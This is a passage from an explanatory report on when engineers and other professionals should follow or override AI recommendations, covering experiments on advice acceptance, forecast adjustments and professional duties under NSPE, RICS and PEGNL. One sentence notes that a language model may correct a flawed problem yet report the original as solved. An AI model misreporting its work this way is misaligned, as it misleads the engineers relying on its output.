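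Both studies tested short, simple explanations that people couldn't check by calculation. An engineer who receives the governing load, the span and the section's capacity can repeat the calculation and find a mistake, so the results don't rule out that such an explanation would help.

### When the software withholds advice

Developers can also program the software to withhold doubtful advice. A forecasting tool trained only on buildings, for example, could give no estimate for a tunnel. Researchers call this abstention. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how it affects people's response to the advice they do get.

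Researchers analysed results from 455 people recruited online who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a way to pay off debt. One group received AI advice on all eight. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was judged useful, and they received no advice on two decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and it always differed from the participant's first answer. The researchers measured how often people switched answers.

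| | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The effect of withholding advice clearly differed between these groups, though the drop from 73 to 68 percent was small enough to be due to chance. Among the self-rated experts, withholding advice seems mainly to have prevented a decline. When their first answer was wrong, experts who received advice every time switched in 57 percent of cases early on and 41 percent later. Among those who had advice withheld, the rate rose from 61 to 67 percent. These last figures come from only 182 decisions.

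The researchers attribute the effect to mental effort, because people who feel competent have to reconcile each recommendation with their own view. Self-rated experts did report less effort when the AI withheld some advice. But in the study's analysis, this reduction in effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance, compared with the 15-point gap, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

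The researchers withheld advice at random, and all the advice they gave was sound. This let them isolate people's reactions to occasionally getting no advice, but a real system would withhold advice when it was uncertain, on hard cases where an engineer may want help most. The study's "experts" were participants whose self-rated financial skill was in roughly the top 30 percent. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to withheld advice.

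If software withholds a schedule forecast, the planner is in the same position as before the firm bought it. Withholding a safety warning is more dangerous, because a manager may take the lack of a warning to mean that the area is safe. A camera system would therefore need to show when it can't assess a scene.

### What construction professionals say they would do

In *The Human Factor in Construction 4.0*, Farooqui, Hassan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 33 people in the US construction industry between June and August 2025. More than 80 percent had over 15 years' experience. Respondents chose what they would do in three situations where digital output conflicted with human judgement.

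| Situation | Verify | Discuss or accept in part | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 73% | 27% | 3% |
| Safety plan | 65% | none reported | 35% |
| Cost estimate | 68% | none reported | 32% |

According to the paper's text, only 3 percent of respondents accepted automated output without review, but its table shows that this is true only for the schedule. In the other two situations, about a third chose to accept or trust. Some of those answers may have meant trusting the human's view, since the cost question set a digital estimate against a human one, but the table doesn't separate them.

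A smaller problem is that the schedule row adds up to 103 percent. Another is that the percentages for the safety plan and the cost estimate are impossible if all 33 people answered, since 21 people would be 64 percent and 22 would be 67, but they fit 34 people. One extra respondent hardly changes the results, but the discrepancy is a reason not to read much into the differences between rows. With a sample this small, even if the 73 percent is correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 85 percent.

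The answers are also stated intentions, and respondents may verify less often on a real project, where checking a schedule can take a planner most of a day. The question also told respondents that the software's output was in dispute, whereas on a project someone has to notice the conflict first.

Farooqui and colleagues also report that people with a stronger sense of accountability were more likely to verify the safety plan, with a correlation of 0.36. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The study tested 12 correlations, and if none of the relationships existed and the tests were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one passing the usual statistical test. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high accountability score means more responsibility or more reliance on automation. The survey's accountability questions were about early-career employees,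 so the scores may reflect what experienced people think of their juniors.

The survey gives some reason to think that experienced construction professionals regard checking as the right answer. It can't show how often they check.

### From students to experienced professionals

People who are sure of themselves take less advice, and of the findings in this section, this is the most likely to apply to experienced professionals. It appeared among people predicting share prices, among self-rated finance experts and among the hospital schedulers, where participants with more confidence in their decisions accepted fewer of the proposed changes. Only the truss study suggests the opposite. Wolczynski and colleagues cite studies of other professions that agree with the majority. In those studies, professional forecasters relied less on algorithms than laypeople did and lost accuracy as a result,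 and experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. The novices were more easily misled by wrong advice.

A firm should expect different mistakes from its senior and junior engineers. A senior engineer may dismiss a correct warning about an unusual frame because she has designed fifty ordinary ones, while her graduate assistant may accept the software's recommendation of a beam that is too light. A firm-wide rule to trust the software more, or less, would help one of them and harm the other.

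The effort of evaluating advice probably matters more at work than in a half-hour experiment. In a field study that Wolczynski and colleagues describe, radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI's input because it was so demanding to deal with. Site managers who receive hundreds of alarms have at least as much reason to stop using them.

Experience should help engineers spot some errors that students miss, such as a retaining wall design that omits groundwater, but it does not protect them from AI errors in general. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports, from tests in healthcare, that experts often struggle to recognise an AI's mistakes and recover from them.

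The percentages should not be generalised to other tools or settings. Participants followed the bracket suggestions 57 to 62 percent of the time with a tool that was right in 71 percent of cases, and the rate could be quite different for one that is right 98 percent of the time. The 78 percent for equivalent brackets is even less reliable, because it did not recur in the second experiment and a real design has far more than three goals. The results on explanations may hold for a one-line reason on a screen, but they are a poor guide to how engineers respond to a calculation from a colleague or a program that they can check.

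The biggest difference between these experiments and practice is in the consequences of a wrong decision. Participants in the bracket experiment received $10 whichever brackets they chose, and no one's licence or safety depended on the answer. An engineer of record, who must sign the drawings, has a strong reason to check a recommendation she doubts. She may also have a reason to follow it against her own judgement, if she thinks a failure would be harder to defend had she overridden it. None of these experiments measured which reason is stronger.

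## Whether overriding improves the result

Overriding the software improves results only if the person is right more often than the software in the cases where she overrides it. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this because it also counts the cases where the two agree.

### Why average accuracy does not settle a disagreement

Suppose an engineer and a tool each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a slab needs extra props. The tool is right 90 percent of the time and the engineer 80 percent. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. On average, the answers divide like this:

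| | Engineer right | Engineer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 72 | 18 |
| Tool wrong | 8 | 2 |

The engineer and the tool disagree on 26 questions, and the tool is right on 18 of those, or 69 percent. If she knows nothing else about a disagreement, she should therefore follow the tool. But if she could override it on only the 8 questions where she is right, she would get 98 answers right, more than she or the tool gets alone. If a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no, overriding improves the result whenever more than half of her overrides are right.

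In practice, the professional and the tool often make the same mistakes, for example because both work from a drawing that leaves out a heavy machine. If they are both wrong on 6 of the 100 questions instead of 2, and each is as accurate overall as before, they disagree on only 18 questions, and the tool is right on 14 of them, or 78 percent. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right. They are both wrong in 6 of the 82 cases where they agree, compared with 2 of 74 when their errors were independent.

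Information that the tool lacks has the opposite effect. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 questions the tool is missing an important fact, such as water behind a retaining wall. It is right 45 percent of the time on those questions and 95 percent of the time on the other 900. The engineer is right 80 percent of the time on both groups, and within each group the engineer's errors are independent of the tool's.

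| | Tool lacks a fact | Tool has the facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Disagreements | 53 | 207 | 260 |
| Tool right in a disagreement | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Engineer right in a disagreement | 44 | 36 | 80 |

In the last column, as in the first example, the engineer and the tool disagree on 26 percent of questions, and the tool is right in 69 percent of those disagreements. But when the tool lacks a fact, the engineer is right in 83 percent of disagreements. If she overrides the tool only when it lacks a fact, the number of correct answers rises from 900 to 935.

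But she has to recognise those questions. For every 100 ordinary questions she wrongly treats as special, she loses 15 correct answers, so about 233 such mistakes cancel the gain. A fact she can point to, like the permit in the foundations example, is a better sign that a case is special than a feeling.

With numerical forecasts, a planner can also choose a value between her own estimate and the software's. Suppose her estimates have a typical error of 20 days and the software's have a typical error of 10 days, neither is biased, and their errors are independent. The best weighted average puts 80% of the weight on the software's forecast and has a typical error of about 9 days. An equal average has a typical error of about 11 days, which is worse than using the software's forecast alone.

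### Planners who adjusted sales forecasts

Sales forecasts are a good test of overrides because researchers can compare both the software's figure and the planner's with what customers bought. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. The companies were a retailer, a food company, a pharmaceutical subsidiary and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*). Their software used conventional statistics, which are simpler than the machine-learning models now sold to contractors. Planners changed an average of 75 percent of the forecasts.

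At the three companies other than the retailer, these changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes take nerve, so planners usually make them only when they have reliable information. Planners seemed to make some small changes mainly to show that they had looked at the forecast. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts they see early on, before they tire.

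Planners were much more likely to improve a forecast by lowering it than by raising it. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast of 600 units to 650 and sales turn out to be 580. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the three companies had allowed only downward changes, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. They blame optimism, often encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. An optimistic construction planner shortens a forecast, so changes that bring the finish date forward need the most careful examination.

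At the retailer, upward changes seemed to make forecasts much worse, raising the average error from 32 to 65 percent. But the planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is higher than expected sales, and calling it a forecast. A contractor could make the same mistake by scoring a cautious promised date as if it were the planner's best estimate.

The study can't show directly which reasons justified a change, and the size of a change is only a rough substitute for the quality of the reason behind it. In a separate survey, 69 percent of companies claimed to record their reasons for changes, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

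### Overrides in shops and warehouses

A firm can't normally see how a rejected option would have turned out, but it can estimate this by following the software's recommendation in some randomly chosen places and the professional's judgement in the rest.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment at a car parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. The software flagged parts for removal from particular stores, and merchants could choose to keep them. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the software in roughly 15 percent of the stores and the merchants in the others.

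The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. The merchants did better than the software on products in the growth stage of their life cycle but worse on mature and declining ones, probably because the software had little sales history for the newer products, while the merchants may have known why demand was growing.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from another large retailer, supports that explanation. Managers who selectively overrode the software improved its forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but made them worse when the managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had misaligned incentives. Both situations can arise on the same construction project. For example, a planner working on an unusual bridge may have much more relevant information than the software has, but also be under pressure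 from a client who has already announced the opening date.

The online fashion retailer Zalando has tested overrides on a much larger scale. An algorithm sets each product's discount in each country, and managers can replace it with a deeper one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked these overrides for some products and allowed them for others. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

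The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products. It included only overrides that ranked in the bottom half on a simple prediction of how the profit margin at the manager's price would compare with the margin at the algorithm's price. Blocking these overrides cut sales by 65 percent but raised profit by 237 percent, probably because profit on these products was close to zero to begin with.

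The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked every override. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, this cut revenue by 38 percent and had no reliable effect on profit overall. Blocking overrides in the better half of the ranking reduced profit. Blocking those in the worse half seemed to increase it, though the increase could be due to chance.

Huelden and colleagues think the managers noticed fashion trends that were missing from the algorithm's data, but also applied the same discount in every country, regardless of local demand. A construction manager would make a similar mistake by adding two weeks to the forecast for every site because one has soft ground. A contractor would struggle to copy Zalando's ranking, which relied on demand forecasts for a huge number of similar products.

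Overrides can also reveal a fault in the recommendations. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouses run by the Chinese company Alibaba, where software tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, which increased packing time. Some had information that led them to a better solution. Others couldn't follow the instructions exactly, or chose not to, for instance because the items barely fitted.

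The researchers wrote a new algorithm that predicted when a worker was likely to switch to a larger box and changed the instruction in advance. They tested it for two weeks in 2018 on 782,360 packages handled by 757 workers. Among the packages the algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

The experiment did not block any overrides, so it can't show whether workers were right to change boxes. It does show that instructions slightly worse on paper can work better in practice if people can follow them. If site managers keep rejecting a schedule because two crews can't fit in the same stairwell, the firm should add that constraint to the software before it questions the managers' judgement.

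### A person with AI against the better of the two

Laboratory experiments can compare a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Current models are far more capable than those tested. The bracket experiment described earlier would not have qualified, because none of its participants worked without suggestions.

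The analysis measures differences in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74 percent of people without it. But the combination scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone, and this second comparison varied with the task and with who was better at it:

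| | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The last two rows show a larger and clearer difference.

One group of researchers used the same set-up to test people and AI on several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent, so people's overrides did more harm than good. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

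If their errors were independent, either the person or the AI, or both, would have been right on about 88 percent of the hotel reviews and 95 percent of the birds. People using the AI came much closer to that limit on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If this holds for engineering, overrides should be most useful from people who outperform the software on their own, and less useful as the software improves. But the analysis compares whole tasks, so it can't show who is right in a particular disagreement.

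A firm also may not be able to use the AI alone, because an engineer of record has to take responsibility for the design. When deciding whether to buy a tool, the firm may therefore care more about the 0.64 gain over people working alone. The −0.54 still matters once the firm has the tool, because it suggests that people override good software too often or in the wrong cases.

In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task in advance and gave each part to the person or the AI, whichever was better at it. The average gain was 0.22, but this was based on just four results and could easily be chance. In floor design, for example, the engineer might set the loads and supports while the software searches for beam sizes.

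### What newer studies add

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that directly measured whether people can tell good AI advice from bad. Changes intended to help people rely on AI appropriately had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced engineers.

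A further difficulty with advice about a whole plan is that a good plan can contain steps that look wrong. Lee and Sinchaisri's *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* describes a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 1,011 people managed a virtual kitchen. Participants assigned chopping, cooking and plating to workers of different speeds and tried to fill the orders in as few steps as possible. Partway through, the fastest cook left.

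An algorithm had drawn a tip from earlier games, to have the server cook two of the four burgers. Players could see that the server was a slow cook, and only 24 to 48 percent followed the tip. By comparison, 83 to 88 percent followed a more intuitive tip from earlier players, to have the server cook once. Yet 19 percent of players who received the algorithm's tip found the best possible solution in the final round, compared with fewer than 1 percent of everyone else.

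Lee and Sinchaisri analysed comments from the 247 people who had received the tip. One player tried it once, needed 41 steps, decided it was bad advice and took 38 steps in every remaining round. Another needed 36 steps on the first attempt, kept using the tip and reached the minimum of 34 in all three remaining rounds. The first player judged the tip after a single attempt, before working out how to organise the rest of the kitchen's work around it.

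A site manager could make the same mistake with a new pour sequence. If software recommends giving a slow crew some of the concrete work so that a faster crew can clear a bottleneck elsewhere, the first floor may take longer while everyone adjusts. The manager would need to try the sequence on several floors before concluding that it doesn't work. Experimenting is much harder on a building site than in the kitchen, where the best solution was known and the most anyone could lose was a bonus.

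### Recruiters with stronger and weaker AI

Even people who can spot the software's mistakes may stop looking for them once it becomes accurate. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and judged the candidates only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that had tested its participants, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

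The recruiters were randomly assigned either no AI or one of three versions. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* gives the versions' accuracy as about 75, 85 and 99 percent. Recruiters knew which version they had. Those with the 75 percent version made more accurate decisions than those with the 85 percent version. They also spent longer on each application, were less likely to select the AI's choice automatically, and improved as they went along. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

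Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking a candidate reduces her payoff by 0.1 but makes her certain of the answer. If the AI leaves her 85 percent sure, she checks, because 0.9 is more than the 0.85 she would expect without checking, and she always decides correctly. If a better AI leaves her 95 percent sure, she skips the check and is wrong 5 percent of the time, so the more accurate AI leads to worse decisions.

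The actual difference between the groups was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out approximate accuracy figures from the paper's results:

| | AI alone | Recruiter with that AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% |

These figures depend on his assumption about Dell'Acqua's statistical method. If they are right, the extra checking added about one percentage point, and recruiters with the stronger AI would have gained more than ten points by accepting every recommendation. These recruiters may have been less attentive than the other group, but they still overrode the AI often enough to cancel its advantage.

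Collins also doubts that the headline result would hold up in a repeat of the experiment, because it only just passed the usual statistical test. He is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The descriptions of the two tools differed in both wording and accuracy figures, so it is unclear which the recruiters responded to. The stronger tool was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some".

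The model assumes that a check always gives the right answer, but recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The assumption fits some engineering work better. An engineer who recalculates a simple beam can be nearly certain of the result, so the final design could be worse if she skips the calculation because she has an accurate design tool. A planner can't check a schedule forecast with that certainty, so reviewing it for longer may just give her more chances to change a good forecast.

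### What a construction study would need

None of these field studies recorded overrides at a construction firm, so a contractor can't learn from them how often its engineers are right to reject a recommendation. The survey of construction professionals and the tests of schedule forecasts described earlier don't show this either.

The method Fildes and colleagues used could work for schedules if a contractor kept the original forecast, the planner's version and the actual date. Researchers would also need to know what the team did in response to the forecast, such as adding a shift.

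If engineers' overrides were really right 60 percent of the time, such a study would need about 200 overrides with known outcomes to have a good chance of showing that they beat a coin toss. Finding out whether overrides based on a specific fact do better than those based on a hunch would take several times as many. A single project is unlikely to produce that many comparable cases, so firms would probably have to pool their data.

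A finished building rarely reveals whether the software or the engineer was right about its structural design, so researchers could instead give both designs to an independent reviewer who doesn't know which is which. For some low-risk choices, such as the order in which crews fit out identical floors, a contractor could follow the software on randomly chosen floors, much as the car parts retailer did in its stores. It couldn't do that with safety warnings, because ignoring them at random would put workers in danger. Researchers could more safely have someone investigate every warning, including those the site manager wanted to dismiss, and record what they found.

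## Professional duties when following or overriding AI

Licensing boards and professional societies hold an engineer responsible for the design she signs, whether she followed the AI or overrode it. Their rules differ on how much she must check, what she must write down and whether she must tell the client.

### What a seal certifies

Each US state licenses its own engineers. An engineer seals a drawing to take responsibility for it. Under the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' AI guidelines (2025), she may seal it only if she was in responsible charge of the work. The seal therefore certifies that she controlled the design, even if she didn't draw it herself. It doesn't guarantee that the design has no mistakes.

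The model law from NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. *Responsible Charge* (2017, revised 2019), from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), is more specific. It requires the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion, either making the engineering decisions or supervising the people who make them. It also says that reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them is not enough if the engineer had no part in developing the design.

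Even a careful review is excluded because a finished drawing doesn't show many of the decisions behind it. For the office floor in the earlier example, someone chose the loads and the deflection limit and told the software to minimise weight. The drawing shows only the resulting beams. A reviewer can confirm that they carry the stated loads without learning that nobody asked about heavy machinery. An engineer has made those decisions if she sets the loads herself and chooses between several options, but not if a client sends her a finished AI design to stamp.

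Some public agencies make most of the design decisions themselves and hire outside engineers to prepare the drawings. In NSPE's view, those engineers should not seal the drawings unless they had full responsibility for the design, and sealing them without it could amount to "plan-stamping", which is unethical. The agency's own engineers can seal them instead. By the same reasoning, if software made the decisions and no engineer directed it, no engineer can properly seal the result.

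An engineer may also have to prove her involvement. According to *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), North Carolina licensees bear the burden of demonstrating responsible charge and must be able to answer questions about their decisions.

### Case 24-2

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the society's code applies to particular situations. It considered AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which the society released in 2025.

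Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report for Client W on a groundwater contaminant and design changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. A was strong technically but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review A's drafts had retired. A gave the client's information to an AI program, which drafted the report after a few refining prompts. A then checked the key facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrases and adjusted some of the wording.

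A prepared the plans with an AI drafting tool that was new to the market and that A had never used. A gave the results a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required. The client was broadly satisfied with the report, but remarked that it read as if two people had written it.

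| Question | The board's answer |
|---|---|
| Was it ethical to draft the report with AI, given the thorough check? | Partly. A was competent and checked the text, but shared the client's information without permission and left out technical citations. |
| Was it ethical to produce the plans with AI, given a high-level review? | Using the tool was acceptable. Failing to keep responsible charge over its output was not. |
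| Did A have to tell the client about the AI? | No, unless the contract required it. |

Engineer A used AI for both the report and the plans and was competent to produce both. The main difference was how carefully A checked them. The board found that A's thorough review kept the report under A's direction and control, but that A did not maintain direction and control over the plans, which A relied on without comprehensive verification.

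This is hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition of responsible charge, because A reviewed the report after the software had written it. The depth of that review seems to have decided the matter. A had also contributed to the report by observing the site for over a year, gathering the material and guiding the draft with prompts, but A gathered the material for the plans too. The case leaves open whether an engineer could seal AI-generated plans that she had recalculated in full but had not directed from the start.

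The board also inferred from the errors that A's review was inadequate. A cursory review would have been just as inadequate if the plans had happened to be correct, but then the client would probably never have complained.

Two details of the opinion are doubtful. The board treats uploading information to an "open-source" AI program as the same as making it public. Open source means that anyone can inspect the program's code, but confidentiality depends on where the information goes. An engineer can run some open-source models on her own computer without sharing anything, while a commercial chatbot with secret code may keep what she types. The board also refers to A sealing the plans, although the facts mention a seal only on the draft report.

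### Two older cases and the comparison with an intern

The board relied on two precedents about earlier technology. In Case 90-6, it decided that an engineer could ethically seal documents from a computer-aided drafting and design system, whether she prepared them herself or directed the people who did. It warned that such systems could become a crutch or a substitute for judgement.

In Case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting engineers with no design experience design and price any construction project, even a highway. He then began to offer design and construction services in a field he had never worked in. The board called this unethical because software can't supply competence that the engineer lacks. Engineer A in Case 24-2 did have the relevant competence, so that case extends the older decisions to a qualified engineer who doesn't check the software's output properly.

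To explain how the software should have been used, the board compared it to an engineering intern. It expects engineers to give AI guidelines and constraints, question its proposal, and make sure they understand it before deciding whether it meets professional standards, as they would with an intern.

The comparison is useful because most engineers already know how to supervise a junior colleague, but it has limits. An intern who doesn't understand a task often produces work that looks uncertain, which prompts a closer look. Client W thought the introduction to the AI-drafted report was exceptionally polished, so the writing gave no such warning. An intern can also explain which assumption he made and why. A language model can produce an explanation too, but it may correct a flawed problem and still report the original as solved, as the earlier tests with engineering problems showed. An engineer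 who supervises software exactly as she supervises an intern may therefore check too little.

### Whether to tell the client

The board gave two different answers on whether engineers should disclose their use of AI. In its discussion, it says AI had shaped both documents so much that disclosure was warranted, citing the duty to give credit for engineering work and an earlier decision, Case 83-3, on acknowledging other people's contributions. In its formal conclusion, it treats AI like other design software, which an engineer need not disclose unless the contract requires it. The board still advises engineers to consider telling the client when AI played a significant role.

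The two passages are compatible if disclosing the use of AI is good practice but not an obligation. Giving credit is a weak reason to disclose it, since a program has no reputation to protect. A better reason is that a client who knows about the AI can ask how the engineer checked its work, or pay for a second review.

Canadian provinces differ on whether engineers must disclose their use of AI. In Newfoundland and Labrador, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), which the regulator approved in May 2026, requires engineers to disclose AI that materially influences a deliverable. Engineers who ignore the guideline could be disciplined. Engineers and Geoscientists BC does not explicitly require disclosure in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has adopted as a guideline, but it asks engineers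 to consider sharing the risks with clients.

### What the professional must record

ASCE's *Policy Statement 573* (2024) assigns responsibility for planning, designing and building to the civil engineer, and states that AI can't be held accountable and can't replace a licensed engineer's judgement. It doesn't explain how to check an AI output or require engineers to keep records.

Hoke's 2025 ethics column, reprinted by IIBEC as *Mishandling AI Tools Puts Engineers at Risk for Ethics Violations* (2025), describes Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. In one test, the system recommended that a hypothetical patient with a history of severe bleeding take a drug that can cause it. Hoke found no reports of harm to real patients and credits doctors for weighing the advice against their own judgement. But she notes that the system mostly confirmed what doctors had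 already decided, so the absence of reported harm is weak evidence that they were good at catching its errors.

The RICS standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), is far more detailed and took effect worldwide on March 9, 2026. Its requirements apply to chartered surveyors, including those who manage construction costs and projects, whenever AI has a material impact on a service. Examples include an AI summary that a surveyor relies on in a report and an AI recommendation about which part of a building to investigate.

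Suppose a surveyor receives a forecast that a building will finish three weeks late. She must write down:

- the assumptions she made
- her main concerns about the forecast's reliability, and the reason for each
- whether anything could reduce those concerns
- whether the forecast is fit for its intended purpose

A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise this decision and accept responsibility for using the forecast. The firm must also keep a register of its AI systems, review a register of their risks at least every quarter, and ask suppliers in writing about their training data. Before the work begins, the firm must tell clients in writing when and why it will use AI.

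If the surveyor decides that the forecast can't reasonably be used, she must tell the client why in writing. This preserves a record of the rejected forecast, but it also makes rejecting a forecast slightly more work than accepting one, which doesn't require a letter.

When software produces outputs in large numbers, surveyors must check random samples at regular intervals, but they don't have to write a decision for every output. The standard gives no sample size, which matters when errors are rare. If 2 percent of outputs are wrong, a surveyor has to check about 150 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

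RICS's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) reports that 61 percent of respondents to a consultation on the draft thought its expectations were realistic. Only 71 people and organisations took part. Some objected to the paperwork, particularly for small firms, and others suggested that a clear disclaimer should be enough. The working group rejected that suggestion because it thought every client should benefit from human judgement, including those who accept a disclaimer.

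PEGNL focuses more on technical checks. Engineers must test a tool on problems with known answers and keep records that an investigator could audit. Because a language model's training data is usually secret, they should document the supplier's reputation and the model's known limitations, and compensate with closer human review.

| | Tell the client about AI? | Records specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
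| NSPE, Case 24-2 | Advisable, but required only by contract | None listed |
| ASCE | Not addressed | None |
| Pullinger and Rowlands, for RICS | Yes, in writing and in advance, if the impact is material | Reliability decisions, AI register, risk register, supplier checks |
| PEGNL | Yes, if AI materially influences the deliverable | Tool and version, its role, sources, checks |

American licensing boards have also begun to address record-keeping. North Carolina's guidelines, approved in July 2025, call for detailed records of data inputs, outputs and checks. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors circulated an NCEES position statement that calls for independent checks and clear documentation, but noted that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026).

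### When someone else prefers the software's answer

A client or manager may tell the engineer to use the software's design because it is cheaper. Suppose the software recommends a beam that can resist a bending moment of 200 kilonewton-metres. The engineer adds the load from a machine, which nobody had entered into the software, and calculates a moment of 240 kilonewton-metres. The client points out that the software has been right on every previous job and wants the lighter beam it recommended.

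Under NSPE's *Code of Ethics*, the engineer may approve only documents that conform to applicable standards, so she can't approve this one. If the client overrules her and life or property is in danger, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority, such as the local building department. Evans describes a similar duty in North Carolina's rules, which include the contractor, other affected parties and regulatory agencies among those an engineer must notify.

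Client confidentiality doesn't by itself require an engineer to stay silent. The code allows disclosures that the law or the code itself requires, and in one opinion NSPE's board read the confidentiality rule together with the duty to protect the public.

The duty applies only when there is danger. If two floor designs both meet the code and the client prefers the one that sags slightly more, the engineer can advise against it and still seal it. Disagreements about schedules and budgets usually fall outside the duty too. EZ-PDH's *Ethics for Professional Engineers* reprints the board's account of Case 82-5, in which an engineer at a defence company reported excessive costs and delays by subcontractors and his employer rejected the reports. The board decided that he had no obligation to pursue the matter further, but had an ethical right to do so as a matter of conscience.

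A planner whose manager replaces a forecast of 140 days with a promise of 100 is in a similar position. The answer changes if keeping the promise requires removing the props from a slab before the concrete is strong enough.

NSPE's rule doesn't specify how sure an engineer must be before she notifies anyone. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the tool was right in 69 percent of disagreements, so if an engineer reported every disagreement, most of her reports would be false alarms. She should therefore check her objection first if there is time. The calculation for the beam takes minutes, and anyone can repeat it. If she can't resolve the doubt and people could die, a false alarm is still a less serious mistake than staying silent.

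Refusing to seal the drawing gives her some leverage when the law requires a seal. The client can look for another engineer, but that engineer must also take responsible charge of the design and can't simply stamp it. Refusing may not end the first engineer's duty. If the client builds with the lighter beam anyway, she still has reason to notify the authorities because the danger remains.

A person who pressures an engineer may face no professional consequences. In NSPE's *Modifying Questionable Prints*, Case 25-6, a senior manager told an engineer to produce a modified version of a set of technical prints. The engineer left the firm without reporting anything. The board noted that its code applies to engineers, so a manager who isn't one may not be culpable under it. The same would apply to a manager without an engineering licence who insists on following the software.

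### When the engineer can't check

All these bodies hold the professional responsible however much the software contributed, so clients and regulators know who is accountable. PEGNL does not accept blaming the software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings. Being accountable also gives engineers a reason to check their designs, although the small survey of construction professionals described earlier found only weak evidence of this effect.

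But holding an engineer responsible doesn't give her the time to check. Suppose software designs a frame with 500 members and each takes ten minutes to check properly. Checking them all takes about 83 hours. If the fee covers 20 hours, she can check 120. If ten members are wrong, she will find two or three of them on average by checking 120 at random. She can do better by concentrating on the critical members and grouping identical ones, but her seal still makes her responsible for the whole frame.

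The surveyor may also lack information that only the supplier has. Respondents to the RICS consultation raised this problem, and the working group answered that a firm can go ahead if it identifies the risks of the missing information and is satisfied with its decision. Even with a written record that the training data is unknown, the surveyor still won't know whether it included any projects like hers.

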